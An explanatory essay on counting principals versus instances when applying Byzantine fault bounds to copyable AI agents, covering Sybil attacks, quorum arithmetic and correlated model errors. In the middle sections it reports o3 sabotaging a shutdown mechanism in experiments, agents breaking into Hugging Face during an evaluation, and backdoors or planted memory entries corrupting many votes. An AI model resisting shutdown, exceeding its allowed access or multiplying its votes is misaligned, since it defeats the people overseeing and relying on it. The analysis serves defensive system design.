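# Counting principals rather than instances when AI agents can be copied

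## What does a fault bound count, and how does copying an agent break it?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of computer science that studies how a group of machines can reach one decision even though some of them may be broken or hostile. Replicated file servers and many blockchains depend on it. Each protocol has a fault bound, a condition on the number of bad members under which its designers have proved it correct. The best known is n > 3f, which means a group of n members can agree as long as n is more than three times f, the largest number of members that may be bad.

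People who build systems out of AI agents have started to want the same kind of assurance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model plus software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. If several agents vote on an answer or check each other's work, a designer would want to offer an honest-fraction guarantee, a promise that holds as long as a stated share of the agents behaves correctly.

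An agent is software, so whoever runs one can start more copies from the same weights (the numbers that training leaves in the model). Each running copy is an instance, with its own context (the text it is working from) and its own messages. A principal is the person or organisation that controls a set of instances and is responsible for them. The bound n > 3f does not specify whether to count instances or principals. The two counts were usually close when somebody had to buy and install each server, but for AI agents they can differ by a factor of thousands.

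### Why agreement needs n > 3f

The field takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes divisions of a Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. When a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Traitors may do anything, including telling one general "attack" and another "retreat". A Byzantine fault is any failure of this unrestricted kind, including crashes and innocent bugs as well as planned deceit. Research on language-model agents has kept this broad meaning. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes an agent as Byzantine if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers, or if it deliberately sends inconsistent messages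 to its neighbours, because the reliable agents cannot tell these cases apart.

Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders "attack", and Lieutenant 2, a traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has to attack, since his loyal commander said so. Now suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2, by the same reasoning, does what the commander told him and retreats. Both lieutenants are loyal and they have done opposite things. (Lamport and colleagues warn their readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to a rigorous proof. The conclusion is correct.)

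Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others which order he received, then takes the majority of the three reports he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three reports and compute the same majority, even if he sent them contradictory orders.

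Later protocols use quorums to reach the same number. A quorum is a set of members whose agreement is enough for the group to act. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes the classic example, a protocol for running one service on several replicas (machines that each hold a full copy of it) over a network like the Internet, where there is no known limit on how late a message may be. One requirement sets a minimum for the quorum size, q, and another sets a maximum.

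The group must be able to go on when the bad members say nothing. There may be f of them, so a quorum can have at most n − f members. The group must also never take two contradictory decisions. Two quorums of size q, drawn from n members, share at least 2q − n of them. If every shared member were bad, they could vote for one decision in one quorum and for the opposite in the other, and both decisions would look valid. The overlap therefore has to be larger than f, so that it includes at least one good member, who will not vote both ways:

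2q − n > f, with q ≤ n − f

With the largest allowed q, n − f, the left side is 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f. The inequality becomes n − 2f > f, so n > 3f.

Suppose a group has four members, A, B, C and D, of whom D is bad, and a quorum is three. If D stays silent, A, B and C can still act. If D helps A and B approve a payment, a refusal would also need three votes, and only C and D could cast them. With only three members, A, B and D, the quorum can be at most two, or D could stop the group by staying silent. But D can then vote both ways, approving the payment with A and refusing it with B, which gives each side a valid quorum.

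Lamport and colleagues proved their bound for messages whose contents the sender fully controls. They also showed that with unforgeable signed messages, loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are, but this result requires that the generals can detect a missing message. Castro and Liskov's replicas sign their messages and still need n > 3f, because on their network the other replicas can't tell whether a silent one is hostile or just slow.

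### What the formula takes for granted

The arithmetic starts from a list of members that everyone already knows. Castro and Liskov number their replicas, and every replica holds the public keys of all the others. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, a replica collects 2f + 1 matching votes from different replicas before it carries out a request, and replicas count as different if they have different numbers and keys. The key serves as an identifier, the authenticated name under which a member's messages arrive. A valid signature establishes that the holder of a certain key sent the message, but not whether the same party also holds another key on the list.

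Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-SecPBFT*, call this a semantic gap in the protocol's security model. The proof treats a node as a public key, but the real actors in the wireless networks they study are physical devices, and an attacker who controls one device can generate as many keys as it likes. The n ≥ 3f + 1 condition (the same bound, written for whole numbers) then fails without any honest node noticing. To address this, they use radio signal measurements as partial evidence that two keys share a transmitter. This evidence isn't available for agents that communicate through web services.

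The other premise is that f is a believable limit. Designers choose f rather than derive it from the protocol. They judge that no more than f members will be faulty at once, or they replace f with a list of the sets of members that may fail together, called fail-prone sets. Castro and Liskov use a single number and assume that nodes fail independently. They add that for this assumption to hold under malicious attack, each node should run a different implementation of the service code and of the operating system, and should have a different root password and administrator.

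Five instances that one company starts from one model meet none of these requirements. They run the same weights in the same software under one account, and one administrator can redirect them all with a single edit. Castro and Liskov's list also combines two kinds of protection that AI agents can have separately. A separate administrator protects against a hostile or compromised owner, and separate code protects against a flaw that every copy has. Two companies that rent the same model have the first kind of protection from each other but not the second.

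*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also challenges the usual assumption of a fixed, known number of bad members, because the compromised share of a deployed system can grow as a malicious prompt spreads from agent to agent or a tampered component takes effect. The survey concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents at all. That seems too strong, since the theorem still covers any group in which the number of bad members stays at or below f, but the possibility of spread removes the reason to believe that it will. The survey's objection that agents' outputs vary at random has more force against Castro and Liskov's protocol in particular. A client in that protocol accepts a result once f + 1 replicas return it in identical form. This requires every correct replica to be deterministic, and two healthy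 instances of a language model may well word the same answer differently.

### What Douceur showed about strangers

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many keys to pose as many members and gain more influence than it is due. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the name, which Brian Zill had suggested to him, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur argued that computers that do not know each other beforehand cannot, in practice, prove that they are distinct unless a logically central, trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a separate party.

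Douceur's model distinguishes entities, the real parties, from identities, which are all that other entities see. A correct entity presents one identity, and a faulty one presents as many as it can get accepted. The model favours the defenders by assuming that every message from a correct entity reaches all the others within a known time and that nobody can jam the network or break the cryptography. It excludes direct physical links between entities because a cable would itself be a form of identification supplied from outside. A defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on the real Internet.

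Without an authority, an entity can test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them. The only direct test is a task that one party could not do for two, such as answering within a short window, storing a large amount of unique data, or solving a computational puzzle by a deadline. Douceur proves two limits on such tests. First, a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as ρ members. Second, unless everyone is tested at the same time, a single party can pass as any number of members by reusing its resources for each test under a new name. Storage tests can partly avoid the second limit, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data, but members must then use most of their storage for the test.

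Vouching does no better. If a group admits any newcomer that v accepted members vouch for, attackers who together hold v accepted identities can vouch for an unlimited number of fictitious ones. Even one attacker with minimal resources can gain multiple identities if the correct members run their tests at different times, by showing one name to the first v members, another to the next v, and so on. With 100 correct members and v = 10, one weak machine can get ten accepted identities.

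According to Douceur, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad parties if each bad party holds g identities. With a one-third limit and five identities each, that is one party in fifteen. The ratio is slightly conservative because the false identities also enlarge the total; the exact limit is φ/(g − φ(g − 1)), here one party in eleven. Preventing parties from holding multiple identities would require near-equal resources for everyone, simultaneous validation across the whole system, and more identities vouching for each newcomer than there are failures in the system. Douceur says these conditions can be neither justified as assumptions nor achieved in practice at large scale.

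The result concerns open systems of strangers, and the only way around it is an authority that issues one identity per party. Douceur points out that many systems rely on such an authority implicitly, for example when they identify a machine by its Internet address, and that an unrelated change in how addresses work can then remove the protection.

### Nine principals and a tenth

Ten principals form a group and each runs one instance. With n = 10 the bound allows f = 3, so any three principals can turn hostile and the other seven will still agree.

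Now the tenth principal starts more instances and enters each as a member. With four instances, the group has 9 + 4 = 13 members. If the tenth principal turns hostile, all four of its instances are bad, and the bound still holds because 13 > 3 × 4. With five instances, the group has 14 members, five of them bad, and the bound fails because 14 < 3 × 5.

In the group of 13, a quorum of nine works. The nine honest members can fill it alone, so the four copies cannot block a decision. To pass two contradictory decisions, the copies would need five honest votes for each, or ten in all, and there are only nine. In the group of 14, no quorum size prevents both blocking and contradictory decisions. If the quorum stays at nine, the five copies need only four honest votes for each decision. When the honest members split four against five, the copies can vote with both sides, and the group makes two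 contradictory decisions. If the quorum rises to ten, the nine honest members cannot reach it alone, so the tenth principal can halt the group by withholding its copies' votes.

If h other principals run one instance each, a hostile principal breaks the bound once it runs at least h/2 instances, which is one third of the total rather than a majority.

After the copying, one hostile principal can defeat a group that previously survived any three. The copying still looks like an improvement if only members are counted, because a group of 14 tolerates four bad members where a group of ten tolerated three, and adding members is the usual way to increase tolerance. Even at 13 members, where the inequality still holds, the tenth principal alone accounts for all four bad members the group can tolerate, and one more hostile member would defeat it.

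The 1982 proof that 3m generals cannot withstand m traitors already involves one party running many instances. Lamport and colleagues let three generals simulate the whole group, each playing up to m of its members. One traitor among the three then corrupts at most m of the simulated generals. If the larger group could survive that, three generals could survive one traitor, which is impossible. If we treat the three generals as principals, the argument means that when three principals run equal shares of a group, adding instances cannot protect the group from one of them.

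### What another member costs

When Castro and Liskov wrote, adding a member meant adding a computer, preferably with a different vendor's operating system and its own administrator. Starting another AI instance takes a sentence of instructions. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, one instance can start another, called a subagent, to do part of its task. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user defines a subagent by giving it a description, a set of instructions and a list of tools. When a task in the main session fits the description, the model hands it to the subagent without waiting for the user. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of the Claude model with its own context window, which does the work and returns only the result. Users can also run many independent sessions in parallel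 and let them pass messages to one another.

From outside, five such instances can be hard to tell from five agents of five different companies. Each has its own context, sends its own requests, and could sign with its own key, since keys are free to generate. Subagents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so the provider's records tie them to one account, but the other members of a voting group do not see those records.

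Running instances for hours costs a substantial amount in computing, but a member that only votes just has to read a proposal and return a few words, and it needs no new hardware, code or staff. Douceur's tests depended on members having roughly equal resources, and a customer of a large data centre can buy enough computing for its copies to pass any puzzle that a small firm's single agent could also solve.

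Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its main internal platform, according to the company's own figure in Soni's Reuters report of September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These agents work openly for Anthropic, as far as the report shows. But a principal that entered 30,000 instances in a single group could break n > 3f even if the group had as many as 60,000 other members with one instance each.

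The theorem still holds for whatever units the designers choose, provided that f limits how many of those units can become faulty together. For AI agents, should n and f count running instances, agents, models, or the people or organisations in control?

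## Which unit should be counted: the instance, the agent, the model or the principal?

A fault bound is only useful if members go bad separately. If one event can turn two members bad together, the designers have in effect counted one thing twice. The test for each candidate unit is therefore what single event would turn all of it bad, and how many votes that event would corrupt.

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, each run three instances in a group of twelve that votes. A and B rent model X from one developer, and C and D rent model Y from another. If we count instances, the group has twelve members, and n > 3f allows three of them to be bad. If we count companies, it has four members and can tolerate one bad member. If we count models, it has two members and can't tolerate any bad ones.

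The table assumes that each company gives its three instances the same instructions and tools, and hosts them itself.

| Unit | What it is | One event that turns all of it bad | Bad votes out of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | One copy with its own context | It reads a hostile input | 1 |
| Persistent agent | A name and a memory that successive instances take over | Someone plants a false entry in the memory | 1, in this vote and later ones |
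| Deployment | A model with fixed instructions, tools and credentials | Someone edits the instructions or steals the key | 3 |
| Set of weights | The trained model itself | A trigger sets off a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model) | 6 |
| Operator | The party that runs the instances day to day | An intruder takes over the administrator's account | 3 |
| Legal owner | The party that answers for the instances in law | The owner decides to cheat | 3 |
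| Developer | The company that trained the model | It ships a faulty update or cuts off access | 6 |

Even "running instance" can mean two things. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper, distinguishes a physical instance (a processor running the model) from a virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever processors run it). A hostile input compromises only the virtual instance in that conversation, while a tampered processor could affect every conversation that passes through it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a view on which changing the model ends the virtual instance even if the user's conversation continues. On that view, a provider that updates its model during a long negotiation has replaced the voter, though the other members still see the same name. Both papers are about where a mind or self might be located in an AI system, but a voting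 group only needs to know which instances go wrong together.

An instance that reads a hostile web page is compromised until its session ends, but if it saves what it read to memory, every later instance that loads that memory may start out compromised.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, place most identity-related weaknesses at the level the table calls the deployment, where an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without changing the model. The same configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, so the three votes in the table could be three thousand. Agents that look unrelated may also share credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (secrets that programs send to identify their account), and only 21.9% treat agents as having an independent identity. Anyone who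 steals a shared key can act for every agent that uses it.

Instances belong to deployments, and deployments usually belong to companies, but different companies can share a model or an operator. A backdoor in X compromises both A and B, even though they may never have dealt with each other. If A and C hired the same hosting firm, an intruder there would control six votes even though every owner was honest. The developer could also stop six instances from voting by cutting off access.

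### Thin and thick identity

Lawyers have run into the same counting problem from another direction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want to know whom the law should hold responsible when an AI agent does harm. (Arbel and Salib are law professors and Goldstein is a philosopher.)

Their example is set in 2030. A user's Claude app offers to speed up the home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on GPT-7. A cluster of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points, and Alexa, Amazon's home assistant, coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the user. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, by entering default passwords, which is a felony under US law. Records show that something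 identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routings, but nobody claims it. The Qwen agents stopped existing months ago. Were the Claudes one actor or eighteen, and who is responsible for what they did?

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into two parts, one of which is thin identity. It ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banking rules tie transactions to identifiable customers. They expect principals to resist, because anyone who might be liable benefits if their agents are hard to trace, and because starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company.

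Thick identity separates the agents themselves into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. Its proponents think the law needs this too, because holding humans liable will often fail. A principal may be dead, bankrupt or abroad. Even a solvent principal within reach may have had no practical way to prevent the harm, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and reviewing them all would cost more than the agent is worth. Proponents compare holding only principals liable to a legal system in which Wal-Mart alone is liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. The employee knows the plan and can easily prevent the killing, so the law needs a way to deter the employee directly. They argue that the law can deter AI agents as well, since agents pursue goals and change course when the consequences change.

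A penalty deters only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty keeps offending. The number of agents therefore depends on how their goals are connected. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, where it has to punish both.

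That is hard to observe in AI systems. An agent's weights, instructions and context may all be replaced over time, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, covers the risk that a model evades human control, but Arbel and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when one system spans millions of instances.

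The twins matter for voting too. If copies of one model share a goal and act on it together, they are a single party even when unrelated companies own them, and a count of owners would miss this. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a statement that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The experiments give this inference only weak support, because the added statement also made the shutdown sound more final.

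### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner gives a secret cryptographic key to an AI manager, and anything an AI does with that key legally counts as an act of the A-corp. The manager can issue limited tokens to other instances. For example, one token might let an instance inspect network settings but not change them, and another might let an instance approve purchases up to $100. A public registry would record the human owners and the A-corp's public keys.

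Under the A-corp proposal, the registry provides thin identity directly, and thick identity should emerge by itself. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that hands full powers to an AI with different goals can lose everything and has no legal recourse, so it has reason to share control only with AIs that want the same things. Suppose an instance told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the A-corp's key, and an instance that wants to book one to Copenhagen asks for powers. The first instance should grant only a narrow permission, such as booking the car to the airport. A-corps whose managers judge badly run out of money and disappear. Each survivor then behaves roughly as one agent, without anyone having to count the instances inside it.

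The A-corp paper answers several objections. One is that it credits AIs with desires and fears, to which it replies that an AI only has to behave as if it pursued goals. Another is that a misaligned AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to stop. The paper replies that resources inside an A-corp are visible and open to confiscation, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue. Confiscation does little, though, against harm that an AI does in a single act. A third objection is that A-corps would concentrate wealth and power in AI hands. The paper replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, quite possibly to a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Owners would also have limited liability, which seems to weaken thin identity. The paper replies that owners could still lose their stake,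 that courts can already reach owners who underfund a company or use it to hide fraud, and that lawmakers could tighten the rule later.

A voting group should count the registered owners of A-corps, because giving every A-corp a vote would create a motive to register more of them. The most important objection for such a group, that AIs might create a new A-corp for every instance, appears in a footnote. The paper argues that the cost of registering and funding each one should discourage this, and notes that AT&T has not spun off millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain nothing by doing so, whereas the owner of extra A-corps would gain votes.

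### A map from identities to principals

Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, formalizes the difference between names and owners in a market where participants exchange bundles of indivisible goods. A mechanism called BRACE computes prices from what each participant reports wanting, and it treats every name that submits a report as a separate participant.

Let N be the set of identities and P the set of principals. The ownership map

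π : N → P

assigns each identity to exactly one principal, and every principal owns at least one identity. The identities of principal p form the set C_p = π⁻¹({p}), and p's share of all identities is s_p = |C_p| / |N|. An identity i is a Sybil if there is another identity j with the same owner, so that π(i) = π(j). Intent plays no part in this definition. A firm that openly runs three agents has three Sybils, including the one it started first. In the group of twelve, π sends three instances to each company and every share is one quarter.

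In a large market under BRACE, no single identity can gain much by misreporting what it wants. Nag asks when this also holds for principals who coordinate several identities. Under regularity assumptions (mainly that prices respond smoothly to changes in the reports), it holds if the largest share held by any principal shrinks to zero as the market grows. But if a principal keeps a fixed share, such as 5%, and has a misreport that would move prices in its favour, its gain does not shrink to zero however large the market becomes.

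Nag also shows that an allocation can be fair between identities but unfair between the principals who own them. If one principal's share approaches one while each of its identities still expects some minimum amount of a good, the promised total eventually exceeds the supply, so no valid allocation exists.

Voting has a sharper threshold than Nag's market. A principal with 5% of the identities can profit a little in the market, but a principal cannot break n > 3f alone until it holds one third of them. In both settings, a result proved for identities must be proved again with π in the model before it can be applied to principals.

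### Where counting principals works

Principals are the right unit when the danger is that someone will deliberately multiply their votes. However many instances an owner starts, π maps them all to that owner, so the number of principals doesn't change.

Reid and colleagues recommend that, among agents that deal with other organisations' agents, each human principal should get at most one root credential and every agent should be bound to a principal in a way that other agents can see. In their worked example, an agent checks a possible trading partner against a shared pool of reputation records. The partner looks popular and well reviewed because it has registered many identities that vouch for one another. Once every endorsement can be traced to a principal, the system can disregard those from the same source.

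Formal models often omit the owner. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes an agent by its identifier, keys, capabilities, model reference and degree of autonomy. Under this description, a thousand agents run by one operator count as a thousand separate agents.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) uses the word "principal" more loosely, and counts the principals whose operations or decisions are necessary for an outcome. It treats a newly started agent as a new identity, even if that agent has the same powers as an existing one. Suppose a payment needs two approvals, and one company's agent is allowed to start another agent with the power to approve. The count is then two, which is informative if the danger is an outsider who has to deceive each agent separately, but worthless if the danger is the company itself.

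### Four cases that strain the map

Agents sometimes act against their owner's wishes, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The map still gives the correct owner, but the owner's good intentions are no evidence about how the agents will vote. A group that counts principals therefore has to treat a principal as bad as soon as any of its instances is bad. This keeps the bound valid, but it makes principals with more instances more likely to count as bad. If each instance independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, a principal with one instance would be bad 1% of the time and a principal with a hundred would be bad 63% of the time, even though about 99 of its instances usually behaved well.

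A hired agent has more than one possible owner. Suppose a law firm rents an agent from a vendor, which runs it on a developer's model. The firm can change the agent's vote by instructing it, and the vendor can change it by editing its configuration. If π assigns the agent to the firm, two rival firms that hire from the same vendor are wrongly counted as independent. If π assigns it to the vendor, the count leaves out the firms' own power to cheat. Otsuka and colleagues describe a delegated identity, in which a verifiable grant traces an agent's authority back to a person or organisation, and each further delegation may only narrow what the agent is allowed to do. They find no deployed standard for verifying chains of several steps. Even a perfect chain would show only who authorised the agent, not everyone who could tamper with it. A better map would return the set of all parties able to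 redirect the instance.

If companies are counted, one owner can raise the count by registering more of them for a fee, just as an owner can raise a count of instances by making copies. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states do not require limited liability companies to disclose their owners, which is why A-corps would have to. Reid and colleagues avoid the problem by issuing root credentials to humans. But an employer could then direct the agents of ten thousand employees, each of whom holds a valid credential, and the count would show ten thousand principals. For votes, control matters more than legal title, and different people often hold the two.

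Some agents have no owner. A company may dissolve while its agent still has prepaid computing time, or someone may start an agent and walk away. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a human owner who refuses responsibility for an agent's actions among the threats that an identity system has to handle. Nag's map is undefined for an agent without an owner. A group can refuse to admit such agents, or assign them all to a single fictitious principal and assume that this principal is bad. The second rule may be unfair to a harmless agent, but it ensures that nobody gains extra votes by disowning agents.

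### Does the right unit depend on the fault?

The right unit to count seems to depend on the threat. The group should count principals to guard against an owner who wants extra votes, and sets of weights to guard against a backdoor. To guard against hostile text, it should count whatever shares the text, which may be one instance, every session that loads the same memory, or a whole deployment. The group of twelve can tolerate f bad votes only if 12 > 3f. It can therefore tolerate any one dishonest company, for which f = 3, but not a backdoor in X, for which f = 6.

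There is a serious case against letting the unit vary with the fault. Byzantine fault tolerance is valuable largely because designers do not have to predict how a member will fail. If the unit depends on the fault they fear, they have to predict it, and they may be tempted to pick the unit that makes their system look safest. An attacker can then exploit a fault they left out or combine two. For example, a dishonest owner might also know the trigger for a backdoor in a model. Principals also have advantages that no other unit has. A principal can sign a contract, pay damages and lose its membership. It usually chooses which model its agents run on, so holding principals responsible for every fault, whatever the cause, gives them a reason to choose carefully. Credentials may also let other members check who owns an instance, which is easier than inspecting the weights on someone else's machine.

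The worry about prediction is right, but it also applies to counting only principals, which relies on the prediction that separate owners fail separately. Companies A and B are a counterexample. The cautious response is to list every event that could turn several instances bad together, including plausible combinations of events, and to require that the group survive each of them. Accountability is a weaker argument for counting principals because it mostly works after the fact. Even if A and B both paid damages for the backdoor in X, the group would still have made the wrong decision. It is also unclear whether either company could have found the backdoor by taking reasonable care.

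The case for principals is much stronger when deciding how many votes each participant should get. That decision does require a single unit, one that participants cannot easily multiply. Models would be a poor choice, since A would have to share its vote with B, a company it does not control and may compete with. A group can therefore allot votes by principal and then test the allotment against every shared cause of failure on its list. How strict that test should be depends on how often instances with the same weights fail together.

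## Do copies of an agent fail together?

Instances can fail together for three reasons. Whoever controls them may give them all the same bad order. They may run the same weights, so an input that misleads one instance misleads the others too. Or they may depend on the same input or infrastructure, such as a shared document or server provider. Separate owners or different models will not protect a group against a forged document that every member reads.

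The effect of a common command hardly needs an experiment, because one edit to shared instructions redirects every instance unless the model refuses, and copies of one model will probably refuse together too. Researchers have studied common weights much more, comparing instances within a model family (all the instances whose weights are the same or derive from a common base model) and models that different companies trained separately.

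### Programs by separate programmers

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate programmers each write a program for the same job, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The computer can then run all the versions and let the correct ones outvote a faulty one. Castro and Liskov advise running different code on each replica for the same reason.

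Knight and Leveson showed by experiment that separately produced versions of a program can fail together, as He and Yu (2026) recount in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. This challenged the assumption that such failures are independent. Different people wrote the versions, and their code differed, so neither a common command nor a copied bug is needed to explain the result. One likely explanation is that some cases are hard for everybody who attempts the job.

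There is less reason to expect independent failures from copies of a language model than from Knight and Leveson's programs, which were written separately. Models from different developers are a closer equivalent to those programs.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much separately developed models differ, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

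On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models guessing at random among them would match one third of the time. Actual pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random guesses would match 12.7% of the time, and actual pairs averaged 42%. Every pair on that leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, matched more often than random guessing would produce.

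Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which features of a pair of models predict shared errors. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with other features held constant, errors matched about 6.6 percentage points more often when the models came from the same company and about 7.6 points more often when they had the same base architecture. Errors also matched more often between models of similar size. Accuracy was the least expected predictor. On Helm, each model's accuracy added about 5.5 points per standard deviation, with a further increase when both models were accurate, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Two companies that each carefully choose the best model may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

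Flaws in the tests could explain part of the accuracy effect. If the answer key is wrong on a question, models that know the right answer are all marked wrong for giving the same answer, which would make the errors of good models look correlated. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are closer to the truth and may therefore attract better models.

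Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A group that admitted both might be admitting nearly the same model under two names, so tests that identify the model behind an instance would be useful.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. By comparison, if 15 voters were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about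 98% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgement affects job applicants. They had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, then considered employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. But an applicant to 20 such employers gets far fewer than 20 separate judgements.

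### Many samples from one model

The comparisons above involve different models. Copies of one model can still give different answers, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and when it is near zero the copies give almost identical answers.

That randomness can be useful. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, described in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a model answered each problem several times and the researchers kept the most common answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose by 17.9 percentage points. If the copies had always failed together, voting would not have helped. *Beyond Exponential Decay* attributes the gain to errors that occur in different places on each attempt, so wrong solutions give different answers while correct ones give the same answer. It also reports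 a finding that the gain from voting shrinks as a model gets better at answering on the first attempt.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) offers an explanation for why copies can correct each other on school maths and yet fail together elsewhere. As the number of samples from one model grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

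Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 80 questions, and only 20% of the time on each of 20 others, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. A single instance gets about 52 of the 100 questions right. A vote of a hundred copies gets nearly all of the first 80 right but nearly all of the other 20 wrong, because most of the copies agree on the same wrong answer. The vote scores close to 80, a large improvement, but adding more copies cannot raise it above 80.

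In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting helps when answers are not easy to check. They used five open models, ranging from a small Gemma model to one of the larger Qwen models. Each model answered every yes-or-no question 25 times at each of two temperatures, so a vote across all five models had 125 ballots per temperature. The questions covered common sense, reading-based facts, expert knowledge, and events that happened after the models' training data ended.

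Voting brought no consistent improvement over asking once. On the factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on single answers and 80.0% by majority vote. The smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 74.0% to 79.9%, but other models' scores changed by only a point or two. On questions about events the models could not have known about, every way of combining the answers did about as well as a coin toss. Neither weighting votes by the models' stated confidence nor picking the answer that was more popular than the voters predicted helped reliably. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

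The samples are small, with 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, so a real gain of a few points could easily go undetected. The researchers' larger experiment used maths problems with 200 samples per problem. On one set of problems, when a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% to 63% on a harder set. On the first set, when more than one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 53% of cases.

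Agreement among copies can still be useful to a group that knows how to interpret it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of samples from one model can get fewer answers right than a mixed panel, yet give a better indication of how likely its answer is to be right. The mixed panel is more accurate only to the extent that its members' errors are less correlated.

### How many votes are a hundred copies worth?

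There is a standard way to turn correlation into a number of votes. Let n instances vote, let each be right with probability p, and let r be the average correlation between two instances' results. It is 0 if one instance's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. The share of instances that are right will vary from question to question, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance as

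p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent voters r is 0, and only p(1 − p)/n remains. The correlated group therefore varies as much as a smaller group of independent voters would, and the size of that smaller group is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

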